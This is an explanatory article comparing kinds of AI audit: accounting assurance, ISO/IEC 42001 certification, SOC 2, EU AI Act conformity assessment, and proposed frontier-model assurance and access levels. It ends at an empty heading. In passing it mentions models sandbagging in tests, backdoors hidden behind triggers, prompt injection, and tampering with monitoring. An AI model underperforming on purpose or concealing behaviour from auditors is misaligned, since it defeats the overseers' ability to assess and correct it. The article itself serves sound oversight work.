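# What "audit" means in AI governance: depth, independence and access

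## What an audit is and how audits differ

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but auditors also examine factories, food suppliers and computer security. Laws, certification schemes, treaty proposals and company pledges on artificial intelligence (AI) now also call for audits.

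The word "audit" covers very different kinds of work. An AI auditor may read a company's safety policies and interview the staff who wrote them, or spend weeks testing an unreleased model. Some proposals would send inspectors into data centres without warning. Drafters often don't specify which kind of audit they mean. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, for example, provides for an external auditor without defining an audit. People who call for AI audits hold four main positions on what an audit must be: an examination of a company's controls and records, a technical test with access that the public lacks, an inspection by a regulator, or verification strong enough to catch a treaty party that cheats.

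### The parts of an audit

Much of the vocabulary comes from two professions. Accountants use *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), better known as ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers checks on almost anything except past financial statements, from greenhouse-gas figures to compliance with a law. Auditors of management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation pursues its objectives, use *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Both documents describe an examiner who gathers evidence, compares it with criteria and reaches a conclusion.

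Suppose an AI company claims, "We release no model until it has passed our dangerous-capability tests." Such tests measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

An auditor of that claim first needs criteria, meaning the standard, law or company claim to judge the evidence against. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. The two measures could give different results for the same customers. ISO accepts laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies as criteria. An auditor may therefore judge the release claim against the company's own test rules, and a company with undemanding tests can then pass.

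Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that the auditor can verify. ISO notes that it generally comes from samples because an audit has limited time and money.

An audit also needs users who will rely on its report. The IAASB describes them as one of three parties, alongside the auditor and the party responsible for the thing under examination. The purpose is to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party. If the responsible party is the only user, the auditor may follow the same method but must restrict the report to that party's use. The conclusion must be in writing, and an auditor who awards a badge or symbol must make a written report available with it.

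In an attestation engagement, the company measures itself and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. The release claim suits attestation because the tests are the company's own.

Some work looks like an audit but does not end with a conclusion of this kind. A consultant may give advice, or an accountant may carry out procedures agreed with the client and report only the facts. The IAASB warns against inappropriate use of the words "audit" and "assurance" in such reports, to avoid confusing readers. The warning applies to practitioners who work under the IAASB's standards. An AI testing firm that does not work under them may call its report an audit unless another rule prevents it.

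### Neighbouring terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and distinguishes terms that policy documents often mix. An evaluation measures what an AI system does or can do, or examines the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. An audit may include both. For example, running dangerous-capability tests on a model is an evaluation, and confirming that the model passed them before its release is verification.

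An inspection is an examination by an authority with a legal right to enter, see or test, whether or not the company agrees at the time. Certification is a formal statement, often based on an audit, that an organisation, product or system meets a published standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent and impartial.

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also use "auditing" to mean searching a model for hidden goals. This is a form of evaluation, and its results could serve as evidence in an audit of a company.

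Audits also differ in the examiner's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or hires an outside firm to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines it. ISO counts both private certification bodies and government regulators as third parties, so the term "third-party audit" can cover an audit by a firm that the organisation chose and pays as well as one by an agency that it cannot refuse.

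### Kinds of evidence

Evidence varies in how much the auditor must take on trust. The weakest kind is the management representation, a statement by the company that the auditor accepts as evidence. For example, a company's head of safety might sign a letter confirming that every model passed its tests before release. The IAASB requires auditors to request certain written representations, including one that the company has provided all the relevant information it knows of. It also says that written representations are never enough evidence on their own, even about the matters they cover.

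Records made at the time are usually more reliable than later spoken accounts, so a test report dated before the release is better evidence than a manager's recollection. But a written policy shows only what staff were meant to do.

The auditor can go further and test whether controls operated. A control is a safeguard against error or misconduct, such as a software lock that blocks a release until a named manager has approved the test results. Even if the lock is well designed and properly installed, staff may have overridden it during the year. To check, the auditor could trace a sample of the year's releases back to a pass and an approval for each, and search the system logs for overrides. The IAASB requires such tests in its more demanding kind of engagement if the auditor expects to rely on the controls, or if other procedures cannot provide enough evidence.

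The auditor's own tests provide still stronger evidence. The IAASB rates evidence more highly when auditors obtain it directly than when they infer it or learn it by asking. An auditor of the release claim could rerun the dangerous-capability tests and compare the scores. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors reproduce a sample of a developer's internal evaluations.

An unannounced inspection leaves the company little time to tidy its records or steer the auditor towards its best-run team. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections in the most demanding audit they describe, which is meant to detect active deception.

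This order is a rule of thumb. The IAASB notes that an outside source may be uninformed or biased, and that gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. Different questions also need different kinds of evidence. Rerunning the tests shows what the model can do now, but the auditor needs dated records, logs or witnesses to establish that the company waited for the original results before release. Consistent evidence from several sources usually gives more assurance than the same items considered individually.

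### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion gives its reader. ISAE 3000 provides for two levels, limited and reasonable, which differ in what the IAASB calls engagement risk. This is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong, or roughly, wrong enough to matter to its users.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. The auditor must study the company's controls over the information, assess where errors are likely and gather evidence in response. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. The auditor may rely on questions to staff and broad comparisons of figures, examine fewer items and do little or no testing of controls.

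Readers can tell the level of assurance from the wording of the conclusion. A reasonable-assurance conclusion is stated positively, as in this IAASB example: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." A limited-assurance conclusion is stated negatively, with the auditor writing that, during the work, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law.

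For the release claim, an auditor giving reasonable assurance would state an opinion that the company released no model before it had passed. An auditor giving limited assurance would report only having found no sign of an early release, and how strongly that supports the claim depends on where the auditor looked. The IAASB requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, but the level can be anywhere from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the work done and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

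Two further rules restrict the use of limited assurance. If a wrong conclusion would have very serious consequences for users, reasonable assurance may be the only level that is meaningful to them. An auditor who sets out to give reasonable assurance but cannot find enough evidence is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, so a clean report on last year's releases gives no assurance about next year's. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, compared with the accountants' two. These levels describe how much the auditors of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) have verified for themselves.

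### Access to the model

People in the field describe the depth of an auditor's access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer does. Grey-box access covers some of the internals, such as the activations, which are the values the model computes while it handles a particular input. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds.

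The boundaries between kinds of access are loose in practice. Brundage and colleagues list black-box access for their lowest assurance level, but they include two things an ordinary customer may lack: the model's logits (the raw scores from which it selects its next piece of text) and the ability to switch off filters that block dangerous requests. They also apply "white-box" to full information about a company's activities, which is broader than access to a model's internals.

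Access to a model is separate from access to the company that built it. An auditor with all the weights of a released model could study its dangerous capabilities in detail without learning whether a manager approved the release before the test results arrived. Release logs, meeting records and interviews would help the auditor find out, and none requires access to the weights.

### Five questions for an audit clause

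How much an audit clause requires depends on five questions: against what criteria, on what evidence, by whom, reported to whom, and with what right to insist. For the release claim, the table gives an undemanding and a demanding answer to each.

| Question | Undemanding answer | Demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Against what criteria? | The company's own tests, which it may rewrite at any time | Tests and pass marks that an outside body fixed in advance |
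| On what evidence? | A signed statement from management and a copy of the release policy | A trace from every release to a dated pass, and the auditor's own rerun of the tests |
| By whom? | The company's internal audit staff | A third party with the skill to run the tests and no stake in the result |
| Reported to whom? | Senior management | A regulator, with a summary for the public |
| With what right to insist? | None; the company decides what to show | A legal power to see systems and records and to question staff |

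An audit can be demanding in one respect and lax in another. A highly skilled outside team may have to rely on documents the company selects, while internal auditors may have full access but report to nobody outside the company.

The criteria need particular care here because the claim leaves its main terms undefined. "Release" might or might not include use by the company's own staff, or a preview for selected customers. "Model" might exclude an update to an existing product. "Passed" means little if the company can set the pass mark after seeing the score. An auditor who leaves these terms undefined could truthfully report that the company kept its promise in a year when thousands of people used an untested system.

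An auditor's right to insist on evidence determines what happens when the company refuses a request. A private auditor can put pressure on the company mainly through its conclusion. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who cannot obtain sufficient evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. Each of these steps may embarrass the company, but none gives the auditor the evidence. The IAASB also cautions that when a court or legislature orders an engagement against the wishes of the party that did the measuring, the auditor may still lack the necessary evidence. A law can therefore order an audit of the release claim without giving the auditor any right to see the release logs.

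## Audits of management controls and records

Certification bodies and accounting firms hold that an audit should establish whether an organisation has adequate controls and follows them. Their auditors read policies, question staff and compare a sample of records with written requirements. They may look closely at how a company tests its models, but they do not usually test the models themselves.

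One argument for auditing management controls and records is that companies don't always follow their own procedures. A company can have excellent safety tests and still release a model without running them, perhaps because a deadline was close. An audit of the release records could reveal this lapse even if the model was harmless. Its findings would also be relevant to future models governed by the same procedures.

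Audits of management controls and records are fairly easy to repeat. Two auditors who check the same release records against the same rule should agree on whether a signature is missing, whereas the result of a model test can depend on how skilfully the tester words the prompts. The same set of rules can apply to both a bank that uses AI and the company that sold it the system. Thousands of companies could therefore undergo these audits, and many could use the firms that already examine their accounts or information security.

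The auditors are also accountable for their work. Accountants need a licence and can be sued or disciplined for a negligent report. The National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* makes a similar argument, that accountants are a regulated profession with established standards. Accounting firms in the United States also review one another's work, and the Journal of Accountancy reports new guidance to help those reviewers spot weak audits of information-security controls. Most of the people who make this argument sell the audits, but the licences and reviews exist, and model testers have no similar system that is as long-established.

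### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for the management system through which an organisation directs its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control listed in the standard's annex. Those listed include defining and documenting how the organisation will verify and validate an AI system, and making sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. The organisation chooses the tests and sets the pass marks.

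The certification body must follow two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, described here from its 2015 edition, sets general rules for certifying management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds rules for AI, including technical competence requirements for the people who do the certification work. The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), links the competence criteria to how new this certification market is.

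Before the audit, the company states what it wants the certificate to cover, which may be the whole business or a single product line. The certification body then works out how long the audit will take. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, which limits how far a body can undercut its rivals by offering a shorter audit.

The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessments and the list of chosen controls, and check that the company has begun to plan and carry out internal audits and management reviews. They then tell the company whether it is ready for Stage 2 and point out any weaknesses that could count against it, which the company can fix before that visit.

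In stage 2, normally at the company's premises, the auditors look for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. They interview people, watch work in progress and check samples of records, so they can miss a faulty record outside the sample. A company with many offices may also qualify to have only a sample of its sites audited.

If the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. They grade it as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise as minor. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together amount to a major one. The company has to analyse the cause and propose a correction. The auditors may not suggest either, because they would then be judging their own advice on the next visit.

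Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the company. Before that decision, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but it need only accept the company's plan for correcting minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

A certificate runs for three years. The auditors return for surveillance at least once in each calendar year except the year of recertification. They need not cover the whole system on a surveillance visit, but they always review the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints and its action on earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole system again. The certification body may also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate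 a complaint, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Neither a certification body nor any company under its control may offer consultancy on management systems. The certification body also may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. A person who has advised a client should normally stay off that client's audits for at least two years. Some firms sell both services through separate companies. Aprio (2026), which is accredited by the American board ANAB, does its audit work through one company and its advisory work through another, under a single brand name. The client still chooses and pays its certification body.

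A certification body's auditors may read the company's test results or watch its staff test a model, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to run their own tests. ISO/IEC 42006 covers matters such as conflicts of interest, competence and audit time, and none of its headings is about testing a client's AI systems.

### SOC 2 reports

Accountants in the United States offer a different product, the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Accountants who commented on the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules described it as a report on a service organisation's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The organisation chooses which of these the report covers.

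SOC 2 is an attestation engagement in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on management's own account of its system and controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, typically several months according to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*.

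A company that installed a software lock on its releases yesterday could receive a clean Type 1 opinion on the lock today. For a Type 2 opinion, the accountant would have to examine releases from the whole period and look for any that bypassed the lock. Unlike an ISO certificate, a Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, so a customer can see, for example, that two of 25 sampled releases lacked an approval.

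SOC 2 predates the current generation of AI products, and the AICPA is revising its criteria. The AICPA opened a public consultation in October 2026 (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026), and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

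### SOC 2 with tests of AI agents

The AICPA has also moved towards technical testing. In October 2026 it announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by issuing a refund or changing software. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported the partners' claim that the offering is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

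The offering joins a SOC 2 examination to certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, so it has no track record yet. AIUC-1 itself has been in use since 2025. According to the audit firm Sensiba (2026), an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical tests that include thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make the agent misbehave). AIUC then issues the certificate. Agents undergo new tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised as an auditor.

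Quarterly retesting helps because a company may replace the model inside an agent several times between yearly audits. The tests can be extensive. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its own products, after more than 900 tests for problems such as invented answers and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an agent.

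However, the certificate covers a particular agent or product and gives little information about the other models a company may be developing. AIUC also maintains the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certification bodies and certify the companies.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

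In the European Union, checks of this kind are becoming a condition of selling some AI systems. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A provider must show that its system meets these requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, before selling the system or putting it into service. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

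| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
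| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the July 2026 amendment, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems. The late standards matter particularly for biometrics, because a provider may assess its own system only if harmonised standards or common specifications exist and it has applied them.

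Under Annex VI, a provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider needs to see the documentation beforehand, although regulators can demand it later. For most uses in Annex III, the assessment the law requires is therefore a first-party audit.

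The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an organisation, which can be a private company, that a national authority has designated for the task. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable answer. The notified body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation for the AI system.

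Much of this resembles ISO certification, but the notified body has stronger rights to evidence. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it must have full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only if it needs that access to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and gives reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. These conditions will probably make such requests rare, but a provider that refuses a justified one risks not getting the certificate it needs to sell the system.

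After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may run additional tests. The provider must allow it into the premises where staff design, develop and test the systems, and must report any planned change that could affect compliance. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Some product laws let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, and the 2026 amendment confirms that adding a high-risk AI system to the product does not remove this choice. The amendment also aims to let bodies already designated under product laws assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the European Commission supervises, and a frontier model does not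 fall under Annex VII merely because it is powerful.

### Signed checklists and unsafe models

Suppose the AI company that claims "We release no model until it has passed our dangerous-capability tests" seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It made twelve releases during the year, and its rules require a checklist for each, with the test scores and a named manager's signature. The auditors sample five releases and find a signed checklist for each, dated before the launch. They compare the scores with the test logs, ask the manager what would happen if a model failed, and find no nonconformity.

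This is useful evidence. It makes a forgotten test or an early launch less likely, and staff have a reason to complete the checklists properly if they know an outsider will read them. The auditors might have recorded a minor nonconformity if one checklist had lacked a signature, and would have had grounds for a major one if the manager had signed all five on the same afternoon, after the launches.

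The main objection to these audits is that a well-documented process can still produce an unsafe model. Suppose a model passes a test of 200 questions about dangerous biology if it gives useful help on fewer than ten. The testers ask each question once and accept the first refusal. A determined user would rephrase the question or split it into harmless-looking parts, and might get help with half of the 200. The model is dangerous even though everyone followed the procedure and every checklist is accurate, and the auditors would not discover this by sampling more checklists.

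The profession's first reply is that a good management system should expose such weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to monitor whether its management system works and to correct what does not. If an engineer had warned in writing that the questions were too easy and management had ignored the warning, the auditors could record a nonconformity. This works only if someone inside the company has noticed the problem, because otherwise the records will contain no sign of it.

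The other reply is that an audit of controls does not guarantee safety and works best alongside technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every aspect of a system. She also warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for a broader endorsement. Desai's firm sells these audits, which makes her acceptance of their limits somewhat more credible. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, some accounting firms already offer to test whether AI systems meet performance criteria.

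This second reply is sound, but it means that an audit of controls is not enough to determine whether a model is safe. In the biology example, the company decided for itself whether 200 questions asked once were a hard enough test, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows. An auditor who wanted to challenge that decision would need expertise in dangerous capabilities and enough access to test the model with harder questions, preferably before its release.

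## Audits that test the system with non-public access

The company with the easy biology test keeps accurate records, so an auditor who read only those records would find nothing wrong. Many organisations that evaluate AI models conclude that an audit must include technical tests, carried out with access that ordinary customers lack. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, holds that auditors also need non-public information about the company itself. AVERI's co-founder Miles Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies should not assess the safety of their own work, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one.

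### Why records and public products are not enough

Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers until it performs well, not by writing its abilities into it line by line, so they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. Unlike an engineer, who can estimate from drawings how much weight a bridge will bear, an auditor cannot work out from a model's documentation whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

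Testing the public product is the cheapest alternative, but it can begin only after release, when the model may already have done harm. Filters may also block dangerous answers, so the tester cannot tell whether the model is able to produce them. Some models never reach the public because the company uses them internally or gives selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also expect deliberate underperformance in tests, which evaluators call sandbagging, to become more likely as models become more capable.

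The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that testers need access to a model's weights and the computers that host it to find some large-scale risks. It says that tests through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software uses a model, would miss these risks.

Access to one model would still leave the auditor ignorant of much of the company's work. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can be right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company:

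- The auditor tests the best-known chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter after the test.
- The model refuses a dangerous request in one chat, but helps when software splits the task into many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can copy the weights from a poorly guarded research server and run the model without its safeguards.

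They therefore want auditors to examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. These cases show that such tests can be useful, but not how many problems they miss. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 still had only the access of an ordinary user. Assessments were usually one-off, took place under confidential contracts and seldom covered how a company managed risk.

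### The definition of a frontier AI audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". Even a careful examination of published policies would not qualify, nor would a test of a public chatbot.

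The definition covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. It applies mainly to models whose weights the company keeps private. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

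Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from demand for deeper audits. The paper still states plainly what a short audit would miss.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers can use the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to judge how far to trust an audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it. The table gives the January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who describe their cost figures as highly uncertain.

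| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off | Selected documents, key staff and written statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs | Decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
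| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware itself | Full access for several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and make a limited attempt to bypass the safeguards. They also read the documents the company gives them and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. This can expose abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation, but not undisclosed models, deliberate concealment or abilities that only a very skilled tester could draw out. Because the auditors take the company's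 statements largely at face value, they also can't tell whether staff follow the documents.

Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. AAL-1 also fits poorly with their own definition of frontier AI auditing. They write that auditing of this kind does not yet exist, but they count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

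AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, attack its safeguards at length and use the model's internals to look for sandbagging. They also compare release checklists and decision records with what staff say happens. An AAL-2 audit can reveal negligence, selective reporting of favourable results and departures from policy in the areas the auditors examine. It can miss problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud.

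An AAL-3 auditor may investigate anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Software monitors for changes in the models and in how the company uses its computers. Compute accounting, which compares the company's computing power with the work it says it has done, should expose a large training run that the company did not disclose. AAL-3 should detect most concealment, but it could fail if several parties colluded or someone tampered with the monitoring software or the chips.

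AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Separate teams check its claims with different tools, and some run destructive tests on samples of its hardware to look for tampering. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. The auditors aim to detect even fairly small secret training runs, with enough confidence to support a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. A wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still let cheating go undetected.

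Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they gave dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that at present AAL-3 is at least very difficult and AAL-4 is infeasible, so the dates are better read as hopes than forecasts. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The period in which AAL-2 audits were expected to become feasible has passed, and it is unclear whether anyone has completed one. The estimate depended on investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Outside testing has continued. For example, SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. But SecureBio's published practices cover tests of models and safeguards, and do not mention the staff interviews or decision records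 that AAL-2 requires.

### Model access, information and time

The assurance levels combine what an auditor receives with what they do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers only what a company gives an outside evaluator, which it divides into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

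Model access is divided into the familiar black-box, grey-box and white-box categories, but black-box access here includes far more than an ordinary customer gets. The evaluator may receive versions of the model from different points in training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Without them, the evaluator may have to ask the same question many times to learn how often the model gives a dangerous answer. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. White-box access adds full use of the model's internal numerical values and more freedom in how to retrain it. In experiments on models with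 public weights, such methods have exposed harmful behaviour that black-box tests missed.

Information about the model covers its training data, the settings and tools it will have in use, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. Disclosure of internal test results, for example, can range from a bare assertion to full reports and transcripts. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. The attestation was useful, but it was a management representation that METR could not check without the results themselves.

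Time can be the tightest limit on an audit. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators using existing tests can usually find only obvious problems. With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat failed runs. But a longer evaluation causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer resembles the one it releases.

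More of one resource can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities let an evaluator reach a statistically reliable result from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues do not think the three resources are interchangeable. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, may be very hard to find through black-box tests even with all the training data. Similarly, an evaluator who has only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

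The paper groups these resources into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in AL2.

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without filters or refusal training | Instructions that the company gives the model; sensitive topics in the training data; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
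| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed methods of the company's own tests; settings that affect the model's answers | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

AL and AAL are easy to confuse. An evaluator with AL3 access could know a great deal about one model and still fall far short of an AAL-3 audit of the company if they never looked at a release record.

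### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

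The Code calls for independent external evaluators to test such models in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company need not use outsiders if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. It may also go without them if it began looking early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions leave room for the company's judgement, since it makes the comparison and conducts the search.

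A signatory must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators must also be able to assess how well the safeguards hold up under attack. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that a company's report on a model should document external evaluations in detail, and that signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, so an auditor could use them long after the model's release.

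The Code does not spell out what appropriate access to a model involves. It refers instead to three standards, which Charnock and colleagues match to their levels:

- "Best practice" means the methods that model providers accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The paper matches it to AL1.
- "The state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The paper matches it to AL2.
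- "More innovative" processes go further still. The paper matches them to AL3.

This mapping is the paper's interpretation, and a regulator may disagree with it. The paper relies on public reports of what companies had provided, and it acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. It presents AL1 as the minimum but warns that best practice may not always be enough to comply.

Current practice fits the levels only loosely. A company that gave evaluators excellent access for one week would fall below AL1 because the time was too short. When the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a model with private weights. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably reduce any that remain. Companies have already provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI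 and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and details of how those safeguards worked.

### Minimum conditions under AEF-1

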